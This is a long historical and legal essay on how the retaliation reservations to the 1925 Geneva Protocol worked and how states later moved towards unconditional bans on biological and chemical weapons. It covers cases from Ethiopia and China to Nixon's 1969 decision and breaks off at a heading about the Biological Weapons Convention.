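# From retaliation reservations under the 1925 Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention's unconditional ban

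## What the Protocol bans and how a reservation changes it

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a one-page treaty that bans the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons. It remains in force and had 146 parties in April 2025 (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons altogether. A state that belongs to either treaty has promised not to use gas, but the treaties differ in what can cancel that promise.

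States that join the Protocol agree "to be bound as between themselves", so whether the ban applies to a government at war depends on who its enemy is and what that enemy has done. Under the CWC, neither matters. Its first article, reprinted by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations for using them. States took nearly seventy years to move from the conditional ban to the unconditional one. That history is also relevant to AI, because many limits on AI now depend on what rivals do, much as the Protocol's ban did.

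### A promise between parties

The 1925 Geneva Protocol states its ban in one sentence. The parties accept the prohibition in earlier treaties on using poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices" in war, extend it to bacteriological methods, and agree to be bound only as between themselves. A later paragraph repeats this limit, saying that a state is bound from the day it deposits its ratification with France, the treaty's depositary (official record-keeper), and that it owes the duty to "other Powers which have already deposited their ratifications".

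The Protocol forbids only use. A party may research gas, manufacture it, fill shells with it and train troops to fire them. The Protocol also has no means of verification, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. A right to retaliate with gas is useful only to a state that has gas, and the Protocol let every party keep some. The most detailed legal study of the Protocol's reservations is *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), which Anders Boserup wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It applies the same reasoning in reverse to germ weapons, arguing that once even retaliation with them is unlawful, a state has no legitimate reason to own them.

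The words "as between themselves" make the Protocol somewhat like a set of two-way contracts. France ratified in May 1926, but the treaty came into force only on 8 February 1928, the date SIPRI lists for Venezuela's ratification, which was the second. The Protocol's 146 parties form 10,585 pairs, and the terms can differ from pair to pair. Zanders concludes from the wording that if one side in a war breaks the agreement, the other may respond with the same weapons. Zanders also concludes that the Protocol does not restrain a belligerent whose adversary has not joined, or could not have joined because it is a colony or an insurgent group.

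### What a reservation does

A state that dislikes part of a treaty can often join anyway and attach a reservation. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) gives the standard definition of a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state joining a treaty "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" for itself. A "declaration" or an "understanding" therefore counts if it has that effect. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force in 1980, so it does not cover the 1925 Protocol. But its text is a fair guide, because the State Department's *Memorandum for the President* (1970), on how the United States might join the Protocol, described nearly the same rules as already part of international law.

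Britain's 1930 reservation is typical and has two clauses. The parties-only reservation makes the Protocol binding on Britain only towards states that have ratified or acceded to it. Under the retaliation reservation, the Protocol ceases to bind Britain towards any enemy "whose armed forces, or the armed forces of whose allies, fail to respect" the ban. France had attached both conditions in 1926, and the Soviet Union and many others attached similar ones. By February 1970, 39 of the 84 parties had reserved a right to retaliate, according to the State Department's count. The terms varied slightly. Belgium would be released "ipso facto", without any further step. The Soviet text covered an enemy's allies in fact as well as in law, and the Netherlands kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not with biological ones.

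The parties-only reservation adds almost nothing, because under the Protocol's own text states already owe the duty only to other parties. SIPRI called the reservation superfluous, and the State Department thought it might be redundant. The retaliation reservation does change a state's obligations.

Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation modifies the treaty for the state that made it and "to the same extent for that other party" in their relations with each other. For example, if Britain may disregard the Protocol once an enemy's ally has used gas, that enemy may disregard it towards Britain once Britain's ally has used gas. The obligations between two other parties that made no reservations stay the same. A state that objects to a reservation can refuse treaty relations with the reserving state, or can let the treaty operate between them without the disputed provision.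 A state that raises no objection within twelve months is considered to have accepted the reservation.

Lifting a reservation is much easier than negotiating a treaty. Article 22 allows a state to do it at any time, without the consent of the states that had accepted the reservation. The state gives written notice, and the withdrawal takes effect for each other party when that party receives the notice. Because the reservation applied in both directions, lifting it also removes any freedom it gave the other parties. The state remains in the treaty with a heavier duty than before. Leaving the treaty is a separate act under different rules, and it ends the duty.

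### Retaliation, reprisal and suspension

A state that has suffered a gas attack might defend its own use of gas on any of three legal grounds, which governments have not always distinguished.

A state with a retaliation reservation promises to obey the Protocol only while its enemies and their allies do. If one of them violates it, the Protocol no longer forbids the state to retaliate. Read literally, the reservation releases the state from the whole Protocol for the rest of the war, however small the violation. SIPRI gives the example of tear gas, which some governments hold the Protocol does not cover. An enemy could still treat its use as a violation and claim release from every obligation, including the ban on germ weapons.

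In a belligerent reprisal, by contrast, the rule still binds. The reply would normally break it, but the law excuses the reply because its purpose is to make the enemy obey again. The reply must therefore be in proportion to the enemy's violation, so a tear gas attack would not excuse a reply with nerve gas, and it must stop when the violation stops. Where the right of reprisal exists at all, a state has it without needing a reservation. Kalshoven (1971), who taught law at Leiden and was about to publish a book on reprisals, wrote to the Harvard lawyer Richard Baxter that he was pleased they agreed on this distinction. Both thought that the reservations had made the Protocol's duties reciprocal, and that reciprocity works differently from reprisal.

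The remaining ground is suspension of the treaty for breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a party "specially affected" by a serious violation to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If a violation by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. The suspending party must give written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. Paragraph 5 removes these rights for provisions that protect the human person in humanitarian treaties, and SIPRI thought it arguable that the Protocol belongs in that class.

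### Four states and one gas attack

In an example with four states, A joined the Protocol without reservations, and B joined with both standard reservations. C, B's ally, also joined without reservations. D never joined. A is at war with B and C, and D is fighting all three in a separate conflict. C then shells A's troops with gas. The table covers only the Protocol, its reservations and the general law of treaties, and leaves out all other rules of war.

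| Who wants to use gas, and against whom | Before C's attack | After C's attack on A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Unlawful | Lawful, if A may rely on B's own reservation |
| A against C | Unlawful | Disputed: A has no reservation to rely on |
| B against A | Unlawful | Unlawful, until A or an ally of A uses gas |
| C against A | Unlawful | Unlawful: C's own breach does not release it |
| A, B or C against D | Lawful | Lawful |
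| D against anyone | Lawful | Lawful |

In the top row, A may use gas against B even though B has not used it. B reserved the right to disregard the Protocol towards an enemy whose ally breaks it. Article 21 gives A the same right towards B, and B's ally has just broken the Protocol. The State Department relied on this reciprocity in 1970, when it advised that the United States could join without any reservation and still "have the benefit" of the reservations that 39 others had made.

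A's position is weaker against C, the state that fired the gas. C made no reservation that A could invoke against it, so A has to claim either that C's breach allows A to suspend the treaty or that its own use of gas is a reprisal. A may therefore have a clearer right to use gas against the bystander than against the attacker, even though A made no reservation itself.

If A does use gas against B, A could argue that its reply was lawful and so did not fail to respect the Protocol. B could answer that its reservation depends on what an enemy does, not on whether the enemy was entitled to do it. The clause gives B some support, because even a non-party's use of gas can trigger it. Suppose that D, a non-party allied with A, had gassed B's troops. B's reservation would release B from its obligations to A, even though D had broken no promise and A had kept its own. SIPRI found the construction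 incoherent because one clause treats the ban as a private contract among the parties, while the other holds outsiders to it.

Lawyers have disagreed over several of these entries, most sharply over A and C. Zanders sees the Protocol as a contract that stops applying when someone breaks it, so A may reply in kind, and the reservations merely emphasised what the text already implied. The State Department (1970), in a report that Secretary of State William Rogers sent to President Nixon that August, read the text as "flat prohibitions" that only the reservations limited to first use. On that view, A's right to retaliate depends on the general law of breach. The State Department believed that this law would be enough, but it foresaw the counter-argument that a state joining without a reservation, when 39 others had made one, might appear to have accepted the ban in all circumstances. It therefore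 preferred to make a reservation. That caution seems justified, since paragraph 5 of Article 60 may prevent A from suspending the Protocol in response to a breach.

Another dispute is over how much a retaliation reservation allows. Read literally, it permits unlimited gas warfare after one violation, for as long as the war lasts. SIPRI doubted this reading because a reservation has to be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and unlimited gas warfare is hard to reconcile with a treaty against it. It concluded that the clause probably gives little more than the right to a proportionate reprisal in kind. It also questioned the entry for A against B, because responsibility normally rests with the state that commits the violation. SIPRI thought an ally would at least have to give active support before it became a lawful target. The term "ally" is also vague in law.

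The largest disagreement is over whether the table still matters. Customary international law binds states, whether or not they have signed a treaty, because states generally follow its rules and regard them as binding. According to Zanders, most countries and scholars now think the Protocol's ban has become such a rule. If so, the two rows that involve D change to "unlawful". SIPRI argued as early as 1973 that custom had made the reservations largely obsolete, since a state freed from its treaty duty is still bound by the customary one and can justify breaking it only as a reprisal.

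The argument is strong for the parties-only reservation but weaker for the retaliation reservation. Customary law arises from what states do and believe, and nearly half of the Protocol's parties had declared that they would not feel bound after an enemy's first use, so the customary rule might itself have banned only first use. Governments also continued to act as if the reservations had legal effect. Mongolia and Nigeria made new ones in 1968, Israel in 1969, and Kuwait and Libya in 1971.

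### Four places for a reciprocity condition

A reciprocity condition is any term that makes one side's duty depend on what another side accepts or does. The retaliation reservation is the best-known example in this field, but a treaty can contain such a condition in four places, and removing it from one does not affect the others.

A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force. The Protocol set a low threshold and took effect between its first few members. Some other treaties require particular states to ratify first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC), for example, needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. If negotiators set no condition, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention applies the strictest one, which is that every negotiating state must agree to be bound before the treaty takes effect.

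The Protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves", so it protects only other parties, and the parties-only reservation restates this limit. SIPRI contrasts the Protocol with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on the conduct of war, which had a harsher condition. They applied only if every belligerent was a party, so one small non-party could stop the rules applying to everyone by entering the war. Under the Protocol, a non-party's presence in a war does not change the parties' obligations to one another.

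The retaliation reservation and the law of suspension in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties both govern what a state may do after another state breaches a treaty. Article 60 applies even when the treaty doesn't mention breach, so negotiators who want a duty to continue after an enemy's violation are wise to say so in the text. The CWC does this with the words "never under any circumstances". It deals with violators separately, in an article on collective measures and sanctions, which the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, lists as Article XII.

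The Protocol has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to such a treaty may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. The BWC and the CWC both permit withdrawal. So the Protocol, though older and more conditional, is on paper harder to leave. The CWC forbids its parties to answer gas with gas, but a party can still respond to a rival's cheating by giving notice and withdrawing. SIPRI noted the same possibility in the BWC in 1973, and for that reason would not say that the treaty formally made the use of biological weapons unlawful in every case. An unconditional ban therefore applies whatever an enemy does, but only while the state remains a party.

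## 1925 to 1945: why states kept a right to retaliate, and what it did

The Protocol began as an American proposal to ban exports of poison gas meant for war. In May 1925 delegations from 44 states met in Geneva, under the League of Nations, to write a convention on the international arms trade. Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed the ban there. Six weeks later the conference produced a separate treaty that banned the use of gas but not its export. The arguments that defeated the export ban also help explain why so many governments later reserved a right to retaliate.

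### From an export ban to a ban on use

When Burton presented the proposal on 7 May, he acknowledged its two weaknesses. Governments would have to distinguish war gases from industrial chemicals, and a ban would cut off countries that had to buy them while letting countries with a chemical industry arm themselves.

The delegates solved neither problem. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reprints the scientists' evidence that General Alberto de Marinis of Italy relied on when he reported for the military committee. André Mayer, a French professor, had found very little difference between making pharmaceuticals and the substances used in war. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University wrote that factories could switch to war gases "almost overnight". On 23 May the Americans proposed a narrower text that covered only gases "exclusively designed or intended" for war, but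 the same chlorine could be used to make bleach or fill shells.

The inequality between producers and buyers was harder still to resolve. In the 1920s several European governments worried less about how many countries had gas than about one country having it alone, so they thought an export ban would create monopolies. Arms Control Law reports that they believed selling chemical plants and know-how to weaker states made everyone safer, and that the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme peaked on the eve of the Second World War.

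Colonel Mehmed Tevfik of Turkey concluded that if one side in a war used gas, and its use was "definitely established", the other should be free to use it too, "if only as a legitimate means of defence". The reservations later put this position into legal form. Zoltán Baranyai of Hungary, which the peace treaty had forbidden to own gas, wanted to exempt protective equipment from any export ban. He warned that a nation might "go to sleep peacefully trusting to an international undertaking" and wake up defenceless.

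The Soviet Union's absence made all of this worse. It had declined its invitation, and it belonged to none of the treaties that restrained the other large powers. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, head of the Polish delegation, told the conference that Poland shared some 1,500 kilometres of frontier with the Soviet Union and had to fit its whole policy to that fact. De Marinis predicted that the Soviet Union "would certainly make reserves concerning the use of toxic gases". By 26 May the military committee had concluded that export limits would badly disadvantage states without an industry, and that a powerful state outside the agreement would endanger even producers that accepted the limits. The committee recommended a special conference to ban chemical and bacteriological warfare, and de Marinis hoped the Soviet government might be persuaded to take part.

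On the same day another American delegate, Hugh Gibson, offered a redraft that placed a ban on use ahead of the ban on trade. In it the signatories accepted the prohibition and agreed "to be bound thereby as between themselves". The phrase came from a treaty on submarines and gas that the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan had written at Washington in 1922, which never took effect because France objected to the submarine rules. Those five governments were inviting all others to join, so they had good reason to limit their promises to one another for the time being. Copying the phrase into a treaty meant for the whole world made that limit permanent.

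The US government was anxious to keep the lead. In early June 1925, Secretary of State Frank Kellogg suggested a much weaker fallback in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Burton)*. The conference would express the hope that states would try to stop exports, and other countries could adhere to the gas article of the 1922 treaty without accepting the rest of it.

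Burton got more than that, with Swiss help. On 5 June Colonel Lohner of Switzerland argued that international law already forbade gas and that the conference should say so. In May the legal committee had failed to agree on whether the law forbade it, and de Marinis had flatly denied that it did. Burton welcomed the Swiss text and said that, with more than forty states present, they could sign the 1922 gas article as a separate agreement and leave it open to others, without needing another conference. He added that President Coolidge was ready to call a conference himself if they would not. Almost every speaker agreed. Norway repeated its view that the League should abolish war instead of regulating it, but did not block the proposal.

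The Protocol's wording preserves the disagreement, so the incoherence that SIPRI later found in the reservations was already present in the treaty. The preamble refers to a prohibition to be "universally accepted as a part of International Law", which is close to the Swiss position, but the operative sentence binds the parties only towards one another.

Poland proposed the ban on germ warfare. On 7 May General Sosnkowski asked that whatever the conference decided about chemical weapons apply equally to bacteriological ones. The drafters kept forgetting this, and the text that came back on 8 June covered only gas. Sosnkowski objected in a long speech, arguing that germs were cheaper and easier to produce than gas, that a state could make them "with absolute secrecy", and that nobody could confine an epidemic to the enemy's army. Burton had no instructions on the subject but accepted the amendment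 immediately. Zanders, who worked through the League's archives and had help with the Polish ones, could not establish whether the idea came from the Polish government or from Sosnkowski himself. The telegram authorising Sosnkowski to sign, sent the next day, mentioned only gases.

The amendment added germ weapons to a text about gas, so the same conditional terms applied to them. Sosnkowski's own argument was also a reason not to allow retaliation with germ weapons, since an epidemic started in retaliation would be as hard to confine as one started in a first attack. The General Committee adopted the text on 10 June, and the first delegates signed it a week later.

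### The first reservations

France ratified first, on 10 May 1926, and its reservation became the model. The Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, prints the early reservations in their original languages in *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955). Five later parties copied the French text unchanged. The Soviet Union acceded in April 1928 with nearly the same two clauses, as de Marinis had foreseen. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa followed in January 1930, Britain and India in April, Canada in May and Ireland in August.

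| State | Bound only towards other parties? | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| France (1926); also Belgium, Portugal, Estonia, Bulgaria, Chile | Yes | A violation by an enemy's armed forces or by its allies; release is automatic |
| Soviet Union (1928), Romania (1929) | Yes | The same, with allies "in law or in fact" |
| Spain (1929) | Yes, and only if they also observe the ban | Any failure by the other state to observe it; allies not mentioned |
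| Britain, India, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa (1930) | Yes | A violation by an enemy's armed forces or those of its allies |
| Canada (1930) | Yes | A violation by an enemy's armed forces or by its allies in law or in fact |
| Netherlands (1930) | No such clause | As for France, but for gas only |
| Czechoslovakia (1938) | No such clause | A violation by any state's armed forces or those of its allies |

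The differences look more like drafting habits than policy, with two exceptions. The Dutch parliament wrote its narrower reservation into the act that approved the Protocol. Spain, in one sentence, accepted the ban towards any state "accepting and observing the same obligation" and explicitly made its acceptance conditional on reciprocity ("sous condition de réciprocité"). That sentence closely follows the formula by which states accepted the jurisdiction of the League's court, so Spain may simply have borrowed it.

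None of the texts specifies who decides that a violation has occurred, or on what evidence. Tevfik's version of the right had at least required proof. Under the British or French wording, a government could release itself from the ban based on a battlefield report that later turned out to be false.

Tractatenblad lists 42 states that had joined by September 1939, 19 of them with reservations. Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Switzerland, Egypt and Turkey joined without any. No single motive explains all nine decisions. The Treaty of Versailles already forbade Germany to make or hold gas, so Germany officially had none to retaliate with, but Bulgaria was under a similar ban and still made a reservation. Poland had talked most about the Soviet danger, and Turkey's delegate had claimed the right to retaliate more plainly than anyone, yet neither state made a reservation.

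The Turkish case suggests that some governments saw no need for a reservation because they read the promise as lapsing when an enemy broke it. If so, the 19 states with reservations and at least some of the 23 without them expected to act the same way. NTI describes the overall result as generally an agreement among the parties not to use these weapons first.

### What the British government told Parliament

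The British government at first refused to join the Protocol, then joined with conditions. In July 1925 the Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the Protocol would come into force "as between those States which have ratified", according to Hansard (1925), the official report of debates.

The government still would not ratify. In February 1929 Sir Robert Thomas, a backbencher, proposed that Britain announce that its ratification would take effect automatically once every other signatory had ratified. Chamberlain refused, and repeated that the government would not ratify "unless all the other signatories are ready to do so" (Hansard, 1929). Only seven signatories had ratified by then.

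A Labour government came to power that June and ratified the following April, when 13 other signatories had joined, but not the United States or Japan. Chamberlain's policy had made reciprocity a condition of joining, so any signatory that delayed or refused could keep Britain out. The two reservations applied the condition after joining instead, so Britain no longer had to wait. Neither minister's answer gives this as the reason, so it is an inference from the dates and the wording, but it suggests that the reservations had the benefit of letting a state join early at little risk.

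Worries about the Soviet Union continued in Parliament even after the Soviets had joined the Geneva Protocol with a reservation, filed in Paris, that was almost word for word the same as Britain's. They had been a party for some time when an MP named Haslam asked Arthur Henderson, Chamberlain's successor, whether he had tried to find out the views of the Soviet government, which did not belong to the League. Hansard records that Henderson said he had not.

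### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both states joined the Protocol without reservations, but the exact date of Ethiopia's accession is uncertain. Tractatenblad gives 18 September, two weeks before the invasion, while *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, in the Dutch government's online register Verdragenbank, gives 7 October, four days after it. The two lists differ in the same way for most other early accessions, probably because one records the day a state acted and the other the day France notified the other parties, which is when an accession takes effect. On either date, Ethiopia was a party before Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas bombs in December.

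Italian forces later sprayed the gas from the air. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League in June 1936 that soldiers, women, children, cattle and rivers had been "drenched continually with this deadly rain". Italy argued that the Protocol did not rule out reprisals, and that Italy was punishing Ethiopian atrocities such as the killing of a captured airman. A retaliation reservation would not have helped Italy's case, because Ethiopia had not used gas. Reprisal was Italy's only legal argument, and it was weak because mass gassing was out of all proportion to the crimes Italy alleged.

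Ethiopia had a far better claim to retaliate but could not, because it had no chemical industry, no gas and hardly any aircraft. Delegates of states without a chemical industry had feared this situation in 1925. The League had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they left out oil and ended in July 1936. No other party to the Protocol used or threatened to use gas on Ethiopia's behalf.

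The Protocol did not bind Japan in China, because Japan had signed it in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970. China had acceded in August 1929, but this did not change the legal position in the 1930s. *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus, 2022) dates China's accession to 1952, but in that year the new communist government recognised the earlier accession and promised to observe the Protocol "provided that all the other contracting and acceding Powers observe them reciprocally".

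Japanese forces began with irritant gases in 1937 and moved on to mustard gas and lewisite, a blistering agent, which they used heavily at Yichang in October 1941. They also spread plague, notably at Ningbo in 1940. Zanders writes that no party to the Protocol has ever broken its ban on germ warfare. These attacks don't contradict that claim, but only because Japan was not a party. China appealed to the League, whose Council declared in 1938 that international law condemned the use of toxic gas but took no further action.

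Earlier cases fit the same pattern. Spain used gas against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927, before it joined the Protocol, and Britain used a chemical smoke weapon against Bolshevik forces in 1919. In the major interwar cases, the side that used gas had little reason to expect a comparable reply. This is good evidence that governments cared about retaliation, but much weaker evidence that the legal right to retaliate mattered, because the victims had no gas to retaliate with.

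### Warnings and near misses in the Second World War

When war broke out in September 1939, Britain and France announced that they would observe the Protocol as long as Germany did. Germany gave a matching promise and kept its freedom to act if its enemies broke theirs. This was in effect a reservation, which Germany had not made when it ratified the Protocol ten years earlier.

The warnings became more specific in 1942. On 10 May Winston Churchill said in a broadcast that Britain would treat an unprovoked German gas attack on the Soviet Union "exactly as if it were used against ourselves", and would answer with gas from the air on the largest possible scale. In June President Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning about China, promising retaliation "in kind and in full measure". A year later Roosevelt extended the threat to all the Axis powers and added that the United States would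 not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

Both leaders went further than the old reservations by promising to retaliate for an attack on someone else. The American warning had no connection with the Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but would not ratify until 1975. The United States therefore had no treaty duty to refrain from using chemical weapons and needed no reservation to retaliate.

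Neither Germany nor its enemies used gas in the main battles in Europe. But in 1941 and 1942 German troops forced toxic smoke or gas into catacombs at Odesa and quarries in Crimea, where Soviet soldiers and civilians were sheltering. Thousands died in one of the quarries, Adzhimushkay. Much of that operation came after Churchill's broadcast, yet neither Britain nor the Soviet Union retaliated. In practice governments treated retaliation as a choice, and sometimes ignored a violation they did not want to answer.

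Japan almost never used gas against American or British troops in the Pacific. Its use of gas in China seems to have declined after Roosevelt's warning, but the Japanese command did not order a halt until 1944, when American forces were close enough to retaliate.

Keeping gas ready for retaliation was itself dangerous. In December 1943 German bombers sank the *John Harvey*, an American ship, in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany used gas first. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80 of them, along with an unknown number of townspeople. Doctors did not at first know what they were treating. The release could easily have been mistaken for a German gas attack, and under the standard reservations such an attack would have released Britain from the Protocol.

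### Did the threat of retaliation prevent gas warfare?

On the deterrence account, neither side used gas because each could reach the other's troops and cities with it, and neither expected to gain from an exchange. This fits the fact that gas was used in Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate in kind, but not in the fighting in Europe. It also fits German decisions about tabun, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in 1936. According to post-war accounts, Hitler asked about it in 1943, and Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at the company IG Farben, replied that the Allies probably had it too and could make more. The Allies did not have tabun, but fear that they did was part of the reason Germany held back.

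But the same fear did not prevent the bombing of cities. British and German leaders expected such attacks to bring retaliation, yet by 1941 both countries were carrying them out. Deterrence also does not easily explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945. Japan could no longer do much harm to the United States with gas, an invasion was expected to cause very heavy casualties, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against Japanese strongpoints.

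Unreadiness explains why Britain and Germany did not use gas in the first years of the war better than deterrence does. In 1939 and 1940 neither had the stocks or the means of delivery for a long gas war. Each also overestimated the other, so both expected to lose an exchange. By 1943 the main powers had produced gas in large quantities, so unreadiness is a much weaker explanation for the later years. It also does not explain why armies with four years' experience of gas and twenty years to prepare had done so little.

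In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. Only the restraint on gas lasted. The submarine rules were the clearest of the three, which suggests that strong rules were not enough. Fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain the difference either, because it applied to bombing as well. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about how to fight a war. British air force commanders had built their service around bombing, and German submariners believed in attacking trade. Neither country's army had planned around gas. German officers in particular wanted a war of rapid movement, and contaminated ground would have slowed their own advance.

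Legro's account works well for 1940 but less well for armies in trouble. That June, with a German invasion expected, General John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed spraying mustard gas on troops as they landed, although Germany had not used gas. One of his officers objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its promises and invite retaliation against a crowded island. Churchill nevertheless supported the preparations. By 1944 the German army was mostly on the defensive and could have used gas to slow attackers, but it still did not, which an army's preference for mobile war cannot explain.

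Richard Price, another political scientist, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the other accounts don't explain why governments singled out gas as the weapon to deter, when retaliation threatens the user of almost any weapon. He attributed this to a moral norm with a political history. Treaties had treated gas as a separate category since the Hague conference of 1899, so a leader who wanted to use it had to justify breaking a rule, unlike one who wanted to use high explosive. The norm also helped cause the unreadiness, because officers saw little point in preparing for a weapon their governments had renounced. Price could also explain some of the exceptions, because the Protocol appeals to "the general opinion of the civilised world", and European governments had long applied such standards less strictly to peoples they did not regard as civilised.

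A moral norm against gas is hard to see in Hitler's decisions, because his government murdered more than a million people with gas in its camps while withholding it from the battlefield. The norm also did not stop Britain from planning to use gas in 1940. It fits American behaviour best, because Roosevelt's dislike of gas was evidently sincere and, in the last months of the war, the threat of retaliation was too weak to explain restraint by itself.

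These explanations partly support each other. If generals disliked gas and had not prepared for it, a modest threat was enough to deter them, and a norm that discouraged preparation made each side's promise easier for the other to believe. The retaliation reservations probably deterred very little. Germany feared British and American bombers and chemical plants, and the United States had made no reservation because it was not a party to the Protocol. The reservations did give governments a lawful reason to keep gas and train with it. They had also put into writing the policy that Britain, France and Germany all declared in 1939, that they would not use gas unless the other side used it first.

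These different motives combined in Britain's decision not to use gas in July 1944. With flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded assessment of whether using gas would benefit Britain. "It is absurd to consider morality on this topic", he wrote, since everybody had used it in the last war. The chiefs advised against it. Gas might bring some advantage at first, but Germany would retaliate against London and Allied troops, and the armies in France were advancing without it. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not make headway "against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

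## 1966 to 1975: an unconditional ban on biological weapons and a late American ratification

For its first forty years the Protocol put chemical and biological weapons under the same conditions, and among its early parties only the Netherlands reserved different rights for each. Between 1966 and 1975 governments agreed never to possess biological weapons, but they kept chemical weapons and the right to retaliate with them. This separation began when governments disagreed about whether the Protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides that the United States was using in Vietnam.

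### The General Assembly and the Protocol

In November 1966 Hungary, then a Soviet ally, proposed that the UN General Assembly demand "strict and absolute compliance" with the Protocol and declare the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons to destroy people an international crime. Canada, Italy, Britain and the United States proposed milder wording, according to the Assembly's committee report *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1966). In the final text, resolution 2162 B, the Assembly asked every state to keep strictly to the Protocol's "principles and objectives" and invited those outside the treaty to join. It adopted the resolution on 5 December by 91 votes to none, with 4 abstentions.

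The resolution addressed all states, not just parties, and made no exception for retaliation. But it called on them to observe "principles and objectives", which governments could define for themselves. The UN General Assembly's *1484th Plenary Meeting* (1966) reproduces the debate, in which the American delegate James Nabrit praised the Assembly for demanding "strict and unconditional compliance". In the same speech he repeated Roosevelt's conditional wartime promise not to use gas unless an enemy used it first. He also argued that the Protocol did not cover herbicides or the gases that governments commonly use to control riots. Hungary's delegate, Csatorday, replied that every gas used in war is poisonous to some degree.

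A year later Arvid Pardo of Malta told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the Protocol was "largely irrelevant and totally inadequate". In the speech, printed in the UN General Assembly's *1547th Meeting* (1967), he pointed out that the Protocol banned only "bacteriological" methods, which left out the most dangerous organisms. It also applied only in war, although some agents were well suited to secret use in peacetime. Pardo wanted disarmament negotiators to start by defining the weapons.

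The Assembly attempted a definition itself in resolution 2603 A, adopted on 16 December 1969. The resolution, *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (UN General Assembly, 1969), declares it contrary to international law to use in international conflicts any chemical agent chosen for its "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants", or any living organism intended to cause disease. The reference to plants covered herbicides, and "toxic effects" was broad enough to cover tear gas. The vote was 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against, while Britain, France, Canada and Japan abstained. Part of the opposition was procedural. The United States denied that the Assembly could interpret a treaty by resolution, and Britain held that only the Protocol's parties could interpret it.

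Resolution 2603 A also made no exception for retaliation, but the UN General Assembly's roll call makes it doubtful that the resolution supports SIPRI's view that customary law had superseded the reservations. The Soviet Union, India, Iraq, Romania, Mongolia and Nigeria all voted in favour while keeping their retaliation reservations. Either they did not think the resolution covered retaliation, or they saw no need to bring their treaty obligations into line with it.

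On 8 December, Italy had proposed a more exact change, which would have invited the Protocol's parties to treat the ban as protecting every country that respected it, whether or not that country had joined. This would have removed the parties-only condition and left the retaliation condition in place. Italy did not press the proposal to a vote.

### Nixon's decision of November 1969

The American government was meanwhile reviewing its own chemical and biological weapons, for the first time in more than fifteen years. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, wanted officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because, he said, it lumped together two separate programmes, according to a staff meeting summary in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

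President Nixon announced the results on 25 November 1969, three weeks before the vote on resolution 2603 A. He reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to incapacitating chemicals, but it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, renounces lethal biological agents "and all other methods of biological warfare", with no exception for retaliation. Nixon limited biological research to defence and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing stocks.

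Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. He said the decision would not leave the United States open to surprise, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. The classified order behind the announcement, the US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also allowed offensive research on biological agents where this was needed to develop a defence. The United States could therefore keep studying what an enemy might do to it, though outsiders would find such work hard to distinguish from weapons research.

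American chemical weapons policy still followed the logic of the old reservations. A government paper, the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), says the programme was meant to deter chemical attack and provide "a retaliatory capability if deterrence fails". That capability required shells, trained troops and factories, and Nixon had just given up their equivalents for biological warfare.

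Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, were hard to classify as either chemical or biological weapons. They are chemicals and do not spread from person to person, but the army made them in its biological facilities. In February 1970 Nixon extended the biological ban to toxins, including those synthesised without using any organism.

### How "never in any circumstances" entered the BWC

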